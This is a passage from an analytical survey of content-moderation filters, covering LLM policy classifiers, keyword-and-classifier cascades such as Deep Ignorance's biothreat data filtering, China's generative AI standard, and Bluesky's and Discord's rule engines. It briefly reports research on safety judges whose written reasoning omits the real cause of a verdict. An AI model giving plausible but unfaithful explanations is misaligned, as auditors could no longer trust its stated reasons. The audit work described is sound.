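According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the design came from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool to label items under a policy, and rewarded it when its labels matched those of human experts. The tool therefore learned from examples, as a classifier does, but it learned how to apply policies in general.

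### Accuracy and cost

Many community rules are hard to turn into patterns. In *Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need* (2023), Cao, Domingo and colleagues judged that simple rule-based methods could not handle 37 of 41 rules from three Reddit communities. They tested two language models of the time, GPT-4 and Llama-2, on the 23 rules of r/AskHistorians, a strict history Q&A forum. For half of the rules, the models had a precision or recall below 70%. Eleven of the forum's moderators saw the results and judged neither model useful for six of the rules.

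The test had only about a dozen violations of each rule, so the figures for individual rules are rough. Each item was labelled only with its most serious violation, so some apparent false positives may have been correct. But the researchers left out every borderline case, which made the task easier than real moderation.

Later tests mostly report F1, a single number that combines precision and recall:

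F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9% for both models on a moderation dataset from 2022. On ToxicChat, a collection of questions people asked a chatbot, the 120b model scored 79.3% and the 20b model scored 79.9%. OpenAI's much larger general model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 79.8% on the 2022 dataset and 81.0% on ToxicChat.

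In a third, stricter test, the model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right about all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model answered 46.3% of items correctly. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, but if there were five and the errors were independent, the model would have been right about each one roughly 86% of the time.

OpenAI names two limits. One is that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, though OpenAI gives no figures. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for eight ready-made safety classifiers on the same two datasets. The best scores were 79.7% and 73.0%, both lower than gpt-oss-safeguard's. But those classifiers had learned their makers' categories, so the results don't test OpenAI's warning, which concerns a company with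 plenty of labels for its own policy. Such a company may still lose some recall or precision by using a readable policy instead of a trained classifier.

The other limit is computing power, since this kind of reasoning took up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner checks only what they pass on. Content the classifiers miss is never compared with the written policy.

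Some newer systems save computing power by not writing out their reasoning. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small model from the French company Mistral that takes a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and returns only a score. Its average F1 on text was 84.9%, which matched the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, a model nearly seven times its size. On a test of unfamiliar policies, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1% and the Mistral model 91.3%. Written reasoning, larger size or both may have helped gpt-oss-safeguard on that test.

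### A thousand posts from Bluesky

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared language models with the moderation system of the social media site Bluesky. They gave the models Bluesky's policy and, because its moderators' internal rules are secret, the published rules of a tool Bluesky uses. They labelled 1,000 random posts by hand and found that 2.7% broke the policy.

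| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |

These figures are rough because the sample had only about 27 bad posts. Bluesky's recall may have been nearer 22%, since the researchers also report that it had flagged 0.6% of the posts. The systems were also compared at different levels of precision. Bluesky's system made no false positives here, and might have caught far more bad posts if half its flags were allowed to be wrong.

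At 55% precision, Gemini wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the harmless posts. The researchers collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, or 3.7 million a day, so at that rate Gemini would wrongly flag roughly 50,000 posts a day. With the full policy, it cost about 1.2 cents a post, or about $45,000 a day for that volume. Gemma 4, which anyone can run on their own machines, was nearly as accurate.

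Given only a short definition of each category, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%.

### A readable criterion and a learned application

By the definition used so far, a language model that applies a written policy is a rule-based filter, because people write its criterion in a form that anyone can read. But the model is a neural network, and nobody can read how it applies that criterion. By contrast, anyone who has a keyword list can apply it by hand and get the same result as the program.

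Consider a policy sentence that Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, give as an example of vagueness: "prohibit offensive content about protected groups". Now take two invented posts:

- "Ten years married, and my fellow queers still ask which of us does the cooking."
- "I wouldn't let anyone from that religion teach my children."

The first post contains a word with a long history as an insult, but the writer uses it affectionately about a group they belong to. The second contains no insult but treats everyone in a religion as unfit to teach. Someone would remove the first if they judged by the words and the second if they judged by the attitude. Nothing in the sentence settles which reading is right. A language model will still return a verdict on each post, which will depend on what it learned in training about what counts as offensive. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats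 as open problems both whether policies allow for reclaimed slurs, like the one in the first post, and whether models follow the policies that do.

Chakrabarti and colleagues would replace the sentence with one that defines violence and prohibits calls for it against members of listed groups. The new rule clearly allows both posts, so if the owner wanted the second one removed, the clearer rule has lower recall. The owner can add a sentence about excluding people from jobs, then an exception for posts that report such remarks, and so on. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. Meta's would take about two hours to read, and few people could then explain how all its parts fit together.

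Language models can apply the same policy differently. Majumdar and colleagues gave a Bluesky policy to two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The models usually agreed, but Gemma labelled a crude taunt about Christ as intolerance, while Qwen labelled it as only rude. When Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better in each disagreement, and their agreement was only fair (kappa = 0.27). More capable models would not settle such cases, because people who know the policy well also disagree.

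A policy's owner can at least find its ambiguous sentences. Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, labelled the same posts under both versions, and read only the posts where the labels differed. They then revised the policy and repeated this until the two sets of labels nearly matched. An owner can also supply decided cases. *Case as Judge* (2026) labels each new post by a vote over the labels of past posts that closely resemble it, and the owner changes the policy by relabelling past posts. Majumdar and colleagues found that example posts worked about as well as written rules for Gemini, but cost 2.7 times as much.

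### When an edit does not take effect

An owner can edit a policy in minutes, but the filter's verdicts may not change to match. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took items that broke rules in a list, deleted only the rules each item broke, and ran the filter again. Every item should have passed. With Qwen3-4B, a small general model, 64% passed, rising to 82% when the model reasoned first. With DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically to apply written policies, only 36% passed. In the other cases, the model kept blocking items after the relevant rules were deleted, presumably because the items resembled things it had learned to treat as harmful.

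*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports the same fault in image filters, which may block risky content even when the policy allows it. The written policy is only part of such a filter's criterion for blocking, and the rest is in the model's weights.

Training can reduce the problem. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their model, CoPE, on the same posts under contradictory policies. A post could violate one policy and be acceptable under another, so the model could not classify posts correctly by relying on a general sense of what is offensive. On posts and policies it had not seen, CoPE had an F1 of 91% for hate speech but only 73% for harassment. GPT-4o, which is far larger, had an F1 of 87% for hate speech. Shieldstral's developers used a similar method, pairing one text with a question that it matched and another that it did not. Adding this material raised F1 from 61% to 84% in their tests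 on unfamiliar categories.

### The same policy in other words

A filter that applies the meaning of a policy should make the same decisions when only the policy's wording changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using records of AI agents' actions rather than social media posts. They rewrote a safety policy in three ways: changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, and moving the exceptions to the front. Three people checked that each rewrite kept the policy's meaning. A language model can give different answers to identical input, so the researchers also ran the original policy three times and subtracted that variation.

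| Model | Verdicts that differed with identical text | Extra changes, all three rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | None | None |

When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly always from unsafe to safe. This was at least three times the effect of any harmless rewrite, so the results are more encouraging than their conclusion that the models react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to real ones. They deliberately included many cases on which people disagree, so verdicts would change less often in ordinary use, although the four smaller models still changed some verdicts on clear cases.

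Rewording did not affect GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable model in the test. But when it received the same text twice, its verdicts differed about 6% of the time, whereas a keyword list always gives the same verdict on the same text. Someone whose post the model blocked might get a different verdict by sending it again. An operator could run each item several times and take the majority verdict, at several times the cost.

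Small models can be far less stable. In a test reported in *Safety-Flag* (2026), models answered by choosing one letter for "flag" or another for "do not flag". On one set of ethical questions, the open model OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of the target items and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones. After the researchers swapped the two letters, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%. The order of the rules can matter too. When Li and colleagues shuffled the list, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. To reproduce a filter's decisions, an auditor therefore needs the policy, the exact instructions around it, the model version and the settings.

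A policy is also harder to repair than it looks, because adding an exception changes the text the model uses for every item. Weng and colleagues found that adding even irrelevant details, such as a version number, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts. After an edit, the owner needs to rerun a set of labelled items to see which other verdicts have changed.

### Stated reasons as an audit trail

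The reasons that come with a verdict could make it easier to trace and contest. Some of the newer filters, including those in *AdaGuard* (2026) and *SingGuard* (2026), name the rule that an item broke. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), by Zhang, Li and colleagues, goes further and builds an appeal around the reasons. Its filter hides posts that a user does not want to see on Chinese social media sites:

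1. The user describes what they dislike, and a language model turns this into a rule that the user can edit.
2. A second model compares each post with the rules. If it blocks one, it gives a reason based on facts in the post, and it can name the rule.
3. The system stores the reason together with the post.
4. If the user appeals, a third model reads that record and proposes a change to the rules, such as an exception for satire.

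On 473 deliberately confusing posts, the system's false positive rate was 74% lower than that of an earlier text-only design. Some of those posts had the relevant content in the picture, so part of the overall improvement came from processing images. A user who appeals can dispute a particular sentence instead of just a category.

The rule a model cites for blocking an item may not be what caused the block. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain "hallucinated content", including language that does not reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply. Wang and colleagues describe filters that identify a request as harmful in their reasoning but then label it "safe", and others that block an item after giving reasons to allow it. An auditor can catch these contradictions by comparing the reasoning with the verdict.

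Reasons that fit the verdict but omit its real cause are much harder to catch. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked language models to compare summaries of documents, and changed only the labels attributing each summary to a type of system. The models' explanations shifted to suit the labels. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which a hint changed a model's answer, but the model's written reasoning often failed to mention the hint. These were not moderation tasks, but a filter could go wrong in the same way. It might block a post because of the writer's dialect but give a plausible explanation citing the rule against harassment.

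According to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), developers of filters that give reasons generally don't test whether those reasons reflect how the filter reached its decision.

An auditor can treat the filter's stated reason as a hypothesis and test it, as with word-attribution methods. If the filter cites rule 12, the auditor deletes rule 12 and runs the item again several times, to allow for random variation. If the item now passes, the rule probably mattered. If the filter still blocks it, either another rule covers the item or the cited rule was not the cause. Anyone can run this test on gpt-oss-safeguard, because its weights are public, if the operator has kept the item and the full text sent to the model.

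## Keyword lists that choose what a classifier reviews

Running a language model on each of hundreds of millions of items is expensive. A keyword list can check them all at almost no cost and pass only the suspicious ones to a learned classifier. This is one kind of hybrid filter, which combines readable rules with a learned classifier. How an operator joins the two determines how much the filter catches and how many of its decisions people can explain.

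### The arithmetic of two filters

An operator with two filters can flag an item when either one fires, or only when both do. Suppose they have recalls r₁ and r₂ and false positive rates f₁ and f₂, and that they make their mistakes independently. The combined rates are then:

| Flag an item when | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either filter fires | 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) |
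| Both filters fire | r₁ × r₂ | f₁ × f₂ |

The word list and classifier from the first worked example, with 10,000 bad messages in a million, would give these results:

| | Word list | Classifier | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad messages caught | 2,970 | 9,000 | 9,297 | 2,673 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 30 | 500 | 530 | 0 |
| Recall | 29.7% | 90% | 93.0% | 26.7% |

Two real filters rarely make independent mistakes. Both may miss a disguised insult, and both may flag a news report about a crime. When their mistakes overlap, accepting a flag from either filter adds less recall than the formula predicts, and requiring a flag from both removes fewer false positives.

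A cascade makes the same decisions as requiring both filters to fire, but it runs the second filter only on items the first flags. Its recall cannot exceed that of the first stage, because items the first stage misses never reach the second. Suppose the first stage catches 98% of target items and the second would catch 90% if run on all of them. If their misses are independent, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88%. Without that assumption, it catches between 88% and 90%.

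With the word list above as its first stage, a cascade could catch at most 29.7% of the bad messages, however good the classifier was. People usually write such a list to block messages on its own, so they leave out words with many harmless uses. A list for the first stage of a cascade should include those words, because the classifier can clear the harmless messages.

The two designs also differ in which decisions come with a readable reason. If either filter can block a message, the operator can point to a listed word in 2,970 of the 9,297 catches, or 32%. Only the classifier caught the other 6,327, so the operator has no such reason for them. In a cascade, every blocked message contains a listed word, but the operator can use it to explain only why the classifier reviewed the message, not why it blocked that message and cleared others with the same word.

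For most messages that a cascade lets through, the complete reason is that they contained no listed word. This helps an auditor looking for misses more than it helps someone whose message the filter blocked.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a cascade to filter the training data of language models so that they would not learn dangerous material in the first place. The filtering was meant to protect open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

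EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered out "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts about virology and related subjects that are close to the knowledge behind biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. According to a web page about the project, this choice let the team be "relatively transparent" about its data and results.

The team used Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, to write the keyword list:

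1. The model read 15,231 scientific papers that contained proxy knowledge and extracted technical terms that were unlikely to appear in ordinary text.
2. In a second round, it judged whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own.
3. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology, so that papers with proxy knowledge accounted for at least 40% of each remaining term's occurrences.

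The final list had 6,178 terms, and a document went to the second stage if it contained at least two of them. For the 430-word page in the C4 example, requiring two matches would cut the chance of an accidental flag from about 8% to 0.35%. Long documents are still more likely to be flagged by accident, since on the same assumptions a 10,000-word paper would have a 59% chance of containing at least two listed words. One filter in Anthropic's study of training data avoids this problem by measuring the density of listed names in a document.

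The second stage was ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers had trained as a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. It scored long documents in chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105. If the score is read as a probability, the classifier removed any document with a chunk that had more than about a 1% chance of containing proxy knowledge.

The language models' main training phase, pretraining, used 500 billion tokens of web text. A shorter "annealing" phase added 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and instructions. The keyword list cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of the annealing documents. Used alone, the list would have removed the other 9.36% of the annealing documents, but with the classifier reviewing the documents it flagged, the filter removed 4.96%.

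Even when the classifier reviewed flagged documents from both phases, building and running the filter took only 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. Without the keyword list, the classifier would have had to read about twelve times as many documents. If those were of similar length, the figure would have risen to about 3.5%. The list therefore saved computing power, but the project could probably have managed without it.

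### What the 98% recall measures

O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on two collections of labelled documents:

| Test collection | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, rewritten versions of them and texts on other subjects | 98.02% | 58.28% |
| The same collection plus labelled web pages | 98.21% | 44.02% |

The second test adds little information about the list, because the researchers took the extra web pages from those the list had already flagged. Every harmless page among them automatically counted as a false positive, and every target page as a true positive. This sampling accounts for the whole drop in precision. It also means that neither test could show whether the list had missed web pages with proxy knowledge.

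The 98% therefore applies to scientific papers and to articles, lectures and exams that a language model wrote based on them. The test papers came from the same source as the papers that supplied the terms, so the list was likely to do well on them. A blog post that explained the same facts in everyday language might contain none of the terms. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's errors on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

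The list's precision on ordinary web text was probably well below 44%. In one version of the cascade, the researchers raised the classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, and the filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about one in nine of those the list had flagged. The classifier may have wrongly cleared some of the others, but probably not most.

They also give no recall figure for the classifier, so the recall of the whole cascade on the test papers is known only to be at most 98%.

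### What the trained models knew

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. They tested proxy knowledge with two versions of questions from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice set. The first version showed the model all four answers and left out questions that three other language models could answer from the choices alone. In the second, the model never saw the answers side by side, and the researchers checked which one it assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

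"List" in this table means that the filter removed everything the list flagged, and "reviewed" means that the classifier had the final decision.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Proxy score, four answers shown | Proxy score, answers not shown | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List | Reviewed | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
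| Reviewed | Reviewed | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Reviewed | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Averaged over the two tests, the unfiltered model scored 14.7 percentage points above guessing and the filtered models scored 5 to 6 points above. Filtering therefore removed about three fifths to two thirds of the measurable proxy knowledge. The differences among the four filtered models are too small to rank them, because each test has about 900 to 1,100 questions and a single score has a margin of error of around three points. The classifier may have let back in some documents that taught proxy knowledge, but not enough to show up in these scores.

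Classifier review during annealing gave an average of 57.9% on the general tests, against 55.5% for the list alone. Most of that gap comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the scores were 54.1% and 47.3%. On the other three tests, the averages were 59.2% and 58.3%. LAMBADA scores can change for incidental reasons. The unfiltered model's score rose by nearly ten points after some extra training on multiple-choice questions.

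Replacement documents may also explain some of the gap. To keep the amount of science similar, the researchers replaced the documents removed in the reviewed version with others that the list had flagged and the classifier had approved. The experiment is better evidence that review halved the number of documents lost than that it made the model more capable.

The filtered models still did poorly on the proxy questions after the researchers tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the best earlier safeguards, which developers add to a model after its main training, withstood less than a tenth as much training. But when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could understand and use it.

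### Recall from the list, precision from the classifier

In the tests on email and Wikipedia, the rules usually missed more than the learned classifiers did. In Deep Ignorance, the keyword list provided the recall and the unreadable classifier improved the precision.

These results are compatible because the researchers could let the list flag many documents wrongly and rely on the classifier to correct those mistakes. Scientists and people who write about AI also use predictable terms and have no reason to hide them. Tice and colleagues designed their hand-made list of AI terms similarly, requiring it to catch all 230 example documents while removing less than 10% of the training data.

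O'Brien and colleagues do not report how well the classifier would have done alone, so their results cannot show which of the two would have caught more at equal precision. A learned filter on a related subject had to make a similar sacrifice, though. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from educational web text with a simple classifier that reads a numerical summary of each document. They used the classifier at two thresholds, and also report how many medical documents would have remained at a third:

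| Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Set to remove nearly all medical documents | 45% | 99% |
| Set for the highest F1 | About 72% | 85% |
| Set to select documents that are almost certainly medical | 94% | 51% |

The 72% precision follows from the reported F1 of 78% and the 15% of medical documents that would have remained. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which didn't suit this task. Glarou and Jaggi cite earlier research showing that a model's knowledge of a filtered subject recovers quickly if even a few relevant documents get through.

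They used the strict threshold to select documents that were almost certainly medical, and periodically adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting them. Precision mattered more here than in filtering, because a false positive would train the model against useful text instead of just leaving it out. At the largest size tested, this model needed about 20 times as much medical text as the merely filtered one to catch up with an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers, though that was still only about two million tokens.

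The medical classifier's 45% precision at 99% recall is very close to the keyword list's 44% at 98%, but these results do not show that the two filters were equally good. The filters covered different subjects, and about 36% of the documents in the list's second test were targets, probably a much larger share than in ordinary web text. The medical classifier's labels also came from a language model, whose F1 was 89% on 300 documents the researchers labelled by hand.

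A filter with 45% precision may do little harm overall but still affect neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct text. Removing the top-scoring 20% of the text did not raise their models' loss on other general web text. But loss on biology questions rose by 0.30 to 0.49, compared with 1.24 to 1.39 on medical questions. Even a perfect filter would have caused some of the rise on biology questions, because medical documents also contain biology.

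### Auditing a list that a machine wrote

An auditor could read all 6,178 terms in Deep Ignorance's list in a long day, but many would mean nothing to someone without training in biology. The paper's random sample of 100 terms includes "kc207813" and "r-lm249". It also includes "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and "firefly luciferase", an enzyme that many laboratories use to make cells glow. From the last three, a biologist could predict that the list would flag a lot of ordinary research.

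Missing terms are harder to spot, because an auditor would need to know the field well to notice them. The model could extract only terms that appeared in the papers it read. The researchers published the instructions they gave the model but, out of caution, left out the passages describing which topics counted as relevant to biological risk. A reader who inspects the individual terms therefore cannot fully check them against the standard used to select them.

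The list is also an unusual rule-based filter because a program generated its terms. People chose the papers, the instructions and the 40% cutoff, but the paper does not describe anyone checking or approving the terms one by one. The terms are still readable, like the entries in Graham's table of word probabilities, which also came from a program.

The list makes some errors easier to trace. O'Brien and colleagues sampled documents that both stages had flagged and found several obvious mistakes:

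- a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid-19
- a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that Covid-19 had cut short
- a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering

An auditor with the list could find the terms in each document that sent it to the classifier, which would explain half of the error. The researchers could only suggest likely causes for the other half. For example, they suspected that translation exercises confused the classifier because they had trained it only on English text.

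The list is simpler to repair than a set of rules with exceptions. The filter only counts matches, so deleting a term can release documents but can never cause it to flag a new one. Rerunning the list needs only ordinary processors. But correcting the list does not change a language model already trained on the filtered text. The developer would have to retrain the model, and training each of these fairly small models took about five days on 128 specialised processors.

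### China's standard for generative AI

China's national standard for generative AI services calls for both keywords and learned classifiers. The current version, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Companies must filter all training data, for example with keywords, classification models or manual checks. To check what users type, they must use "keywords, classification models, and other means". If a model runs on a user's own device, they must check its output with technologies such as keyword libraries, and update the libraries when the device is online.

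An appendix, marked "for reference", gives minimum sizes for the keyword library:

- at least 10,000 keywords in total
- at least 200 for each of eight risks that the standard groups under violations of "socialist core values", including subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism and pornography
- at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination
- an update at least once a week

The minimums for the 17 risks add up to 2,500 keywords, so companies can choose how to distribute the other 7,500. A large total does not guarantee good coverage of every risk. Weekly updates help the library keep up with new coded language, but an auditor's copy soon goes out of date.

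The classification models are supposed to cover all 31 risks in the standard. The additional 14 include disclosure of trade secrets, defamation and inaccurate medical information. These would be very hard to catch with keywords, because whether a sentence is defamatory or wrong depends on facts outside it. Leaving them to the classifiers makes sense, but they are the hardest risks to define, and a classifier's decisions are harder to inspect than a keyword list.

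The rule on user input does not specify how to combine the two tools. A company could block a message when either one flags it. It could instead use the keywords to choose what the classifier reviews, which would catch less but produce fewer false positives.

The appendix also describes how to check filtered training data. People examine at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. This check limits how much bad material remains, but it is a weak test of the filter's recall. The standard allows companies to collect from sources with up to 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content. A filter with no false positives would need a recall of only about 21% to reduce that share from 5% to 4%. Data that started below 4% would pass the check without any filtering.

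A second check uses keywords and classifiers on at least 10% of the data and requires 98% to be acceptable. If a company uses the same tools for this check as for the original filtering, the check will find almost nothing, however much the filtering missed.

The standard also includes a measure meant to limit overblocking. Companies should keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, including questions about China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups. These questions test for false positives on the subjects where a long keyword library is most likely to cause them.

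According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could use AI safety methods for censorship, keyword matching can more easily remove specific facts or historical events from training data, while model-based filtering can also remove abstract ideas and viewpoints. If someone leaked a keyword library, readers could see which events and phrases a company was removing, as they could with CYBERsitter's list, but they would have to test a leaked classifier on one subject after another. The standard requires companies to give users a summary of their models and algorithms, but its transparency rules do not mention the keyword library.

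## Readable rules built on or around a classifier

When a cascade begins with a keyword list, anyone can read why an item went to the classifier, but not why the classifier then blocked it. In some newer hybrid filters, the classifier scores each item first, and people write readable rules that turn the scores into actions. In SpamAssassin, by contrast, developers wrote the tests and a program set the points for each.

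Bluesky, which has nearly 40 million users, moderates images this way:

1. Bluesky sends each image to a commercial classifier from the company Hive.
2. The classifier returns 128 scores between 0 and 1, each for something the image might show, such as a sex act, underwear or a corpse.
3. Bluesky's rule engine, Automod, compares 16 of these scores with fixed thresholds and ignores the rest.
4. If a score is high enough, Automod labels the post. Depending on the label and the user's settings, Bluesky then hides the post, adds a warning or just shows the label.

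Bluesky's rules apply labels based on scores from Hive's classifier. One rule applies "self-harm" if the self-harm score is 0.96 or more, and another applies "porn" if the score for sexual activity is 0.90 or more. Bluesky published the rules as open-source code in April 2024, but Hive's classifier is secret.

A programmer can change a rule without retraining anything. For example, an edit recorded in a copy of Bluesky's code, *new accounts, sexual profile, as report not auto-label*, adds nine lines and removes one. The edited program reports a profile to moderators instead of labelling it "sexual" if the account is less than two days old. The edit doesn't affect older accounts or other labels.

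### An audit of Bluesky

Bluesky publishes streams of all posts and all the labels it applies, so outsiders can sample posts with and without labels and estimate precision and recall without the company's help. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) did this in September, using 10.7 million labels that Bluesky applied to posts in 2025.

The time between a post and its label suggests whether a program or a person applied it. The median delay was 5.5 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude". Bluesky's transparency report confirms that programs apply most of the labels for sexual and graphic images, while people apply "rude", "intolerant" and "threat".

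To measure precision, the auditors took 1,000 labelled posts, about 111 for each of nine labels, and judged whether each post was harmful. They agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of the posts. Agreement was 90.3% for automatic labels and 75.5% for labels that involved people. By label, it ranged from 100% for "porn" to 51% for "rude". Nearly all the "rude" posts were replies, and the auditors saw them without the rest of the conversation, so some of the disagreement may be the auditors' mistake.

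The 83.7% precision gives every label equal weight. Weighting each label by its frequency raises the precision to about 95%, because roughly 70% of the labels Bluesky applied were "porn".

To measure recall, they judged 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled six. The confidence intervals show how little such small counts can establish:

| Harmful posts in the random sample | Labelled by Bluesky | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
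|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 6 | 22% | 11% to 41% |
| 10 of a kind that programs label | 6 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 17 of a kind that people label | 0 | 0% | 0% to 18% |

The 22% is a poor measure of the automatic filter because most of the misses were posts that only a person would have labelled, and moderators mainly review what users report. The 60% is the relevant figure for the filter, but it could easily be off by 25 percentage points. Estimating it to within ten points would take about 92 harmful posts of the kind the filter is meant to label, and finding that many would take a random sample of roughly 9,200 posts.

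Majumdar and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, reported 12% recall for Bluesky. The difference between that and this 22% is only about three posts in a sample of 1,000.

### Why the automatic filter missed posts

Four missed posts are too few to study, so Singh and colleagues looked for more. They took 336 single-image posts with automatic labels and, for each, searched 40 million other posts for the most similar unlabelled one. They then ran both sets through Hive's classifier and their own copy of Automod. The copy flagged 311 of the 336 labelled posts, so it was a good but imperfect substitute for Bluesky's system.

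The copy also flagged 47 of the unlabelled posts. Two people read the other 289 and judged 36 of them harmful. Because the rules were public, the auditors could sort these 36 misses by cause:

- In 22 posts, a score that Automod uses was at least 0.55 but below the threshold.
- In the other 14, none of those scores came close, but a score that Automod ignores was 0.80 or higher.

The auditors could address the 22 posts by lowering a threshold and the 14 by writing a new rule. If a single neural network had made the decisions, they could still have listed all 36 but would have had trouble finding out what to change.

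Either repair would also flag some harmless posts, and the audit did not measure how many. Some of the near misses were not very close. The underwear scores typically fell 0.07 or 0.08 short of the threshold, but the self-harm scores fell 0.21 short, and a threshold of 0.75 might flag many harmless pictures. All 14 posts in the other group scored high for "suggestive", a category that includes shirtless men and people in swimwear. Bluesky may have left that category out on purpose to avoid labelling beach photographs.

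The 36 posts cannot be used to measure recall either, because the auditors chose the 336 for their similarity to harmful posts. The 47 posts that only the copy flagged remain unexplained. Bluesky may have changed its rules, used another version of Hive's classifier or removed some labels on appeal.

Any filter with a threshold can treat very different scores alike, including a filter that nobody can read. Singh and colleagues call Automod's rules brittle for this reason, because a score of 0.89 for sexual activity has the same effect as 0.10. A more specific weakness is that most of the rules test one score at a time, so several fairly high scores don't add up to a label. In SpamAssassin, several weak signs could together mark a message as spam.

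The published rules do not explain the scores. Some posts labelled "self-harm" contained an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, which people had shared to protest against the erasure of slavery from history. A reader of the rules can infer that the self-harm score was probably at least 0.96 but can only guess why, though the scars are an obvious possible cause. Bluesky could raise the threshold or add an exception, but only Hive could retrain the classifier to distinguish scars like these from those of self-harm.

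The published rules may no longer be in use. The auditors could not establish whether they were, and Bluesky has since moved to another rule engine.

### Open-source rule engines

The new engine is Osprey, which the chat service Discord developed and released as open-source software with ROOST. Miller and Ayu's *Osprey* explains that staff write its rules in a simplified language based on Python. A rule might label an account as a spammer if its email address belongs to a known spammer. Rules can also call functions, including one that fetches a score between 0 and 1 from a model that detects spam links, so a rule can combine a learned score with plain facts about an account. Staff can search a record of past events to see what the rules did.

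In December 2025, Discord's system of this kind had 2,288 rules and processed about 400 million user actions a day. An average action involved around 500 rules, far too many for anyone to predict the result by reading them.

According to ROOST (2026), Bluesky's analysts had to ask an engineer to change Automod's rules, because the rules were part of a Go program. With Osprey they write their own, and the number of new rules rose from 13 to 22 a month. One rule of about 20 lines labels new accounts as spammers if they come from certain countries and link to a known T-shirt spam site. The increase suggests that readable rules are easier to repair when the people who find the errors can edit them. However, ROOST was promoting its own product, and the increase is not evidence that Bluesky catches more spam or makes fewer mistakes.

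Discord made the Osprey engine open source but did not publish its full set of rules and functions, some of which depend on internal databases. An outsider can therefore learn how Discord's rules work in general but not what they are. Shen reports in *Osprey 1.1.0* that even investigators who used Osprey could not tell which rules their own system was running without reading its source code.

### Training a model from rules

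Rules can also help to train a classifier. Clarke, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Rule By Example*, built a hate speech filter from a list of 2,957 words and phrases. They treated each entry as a rule and paired it with an exemplar, a real post that the rule had correctly caught. The filter then works as follows:

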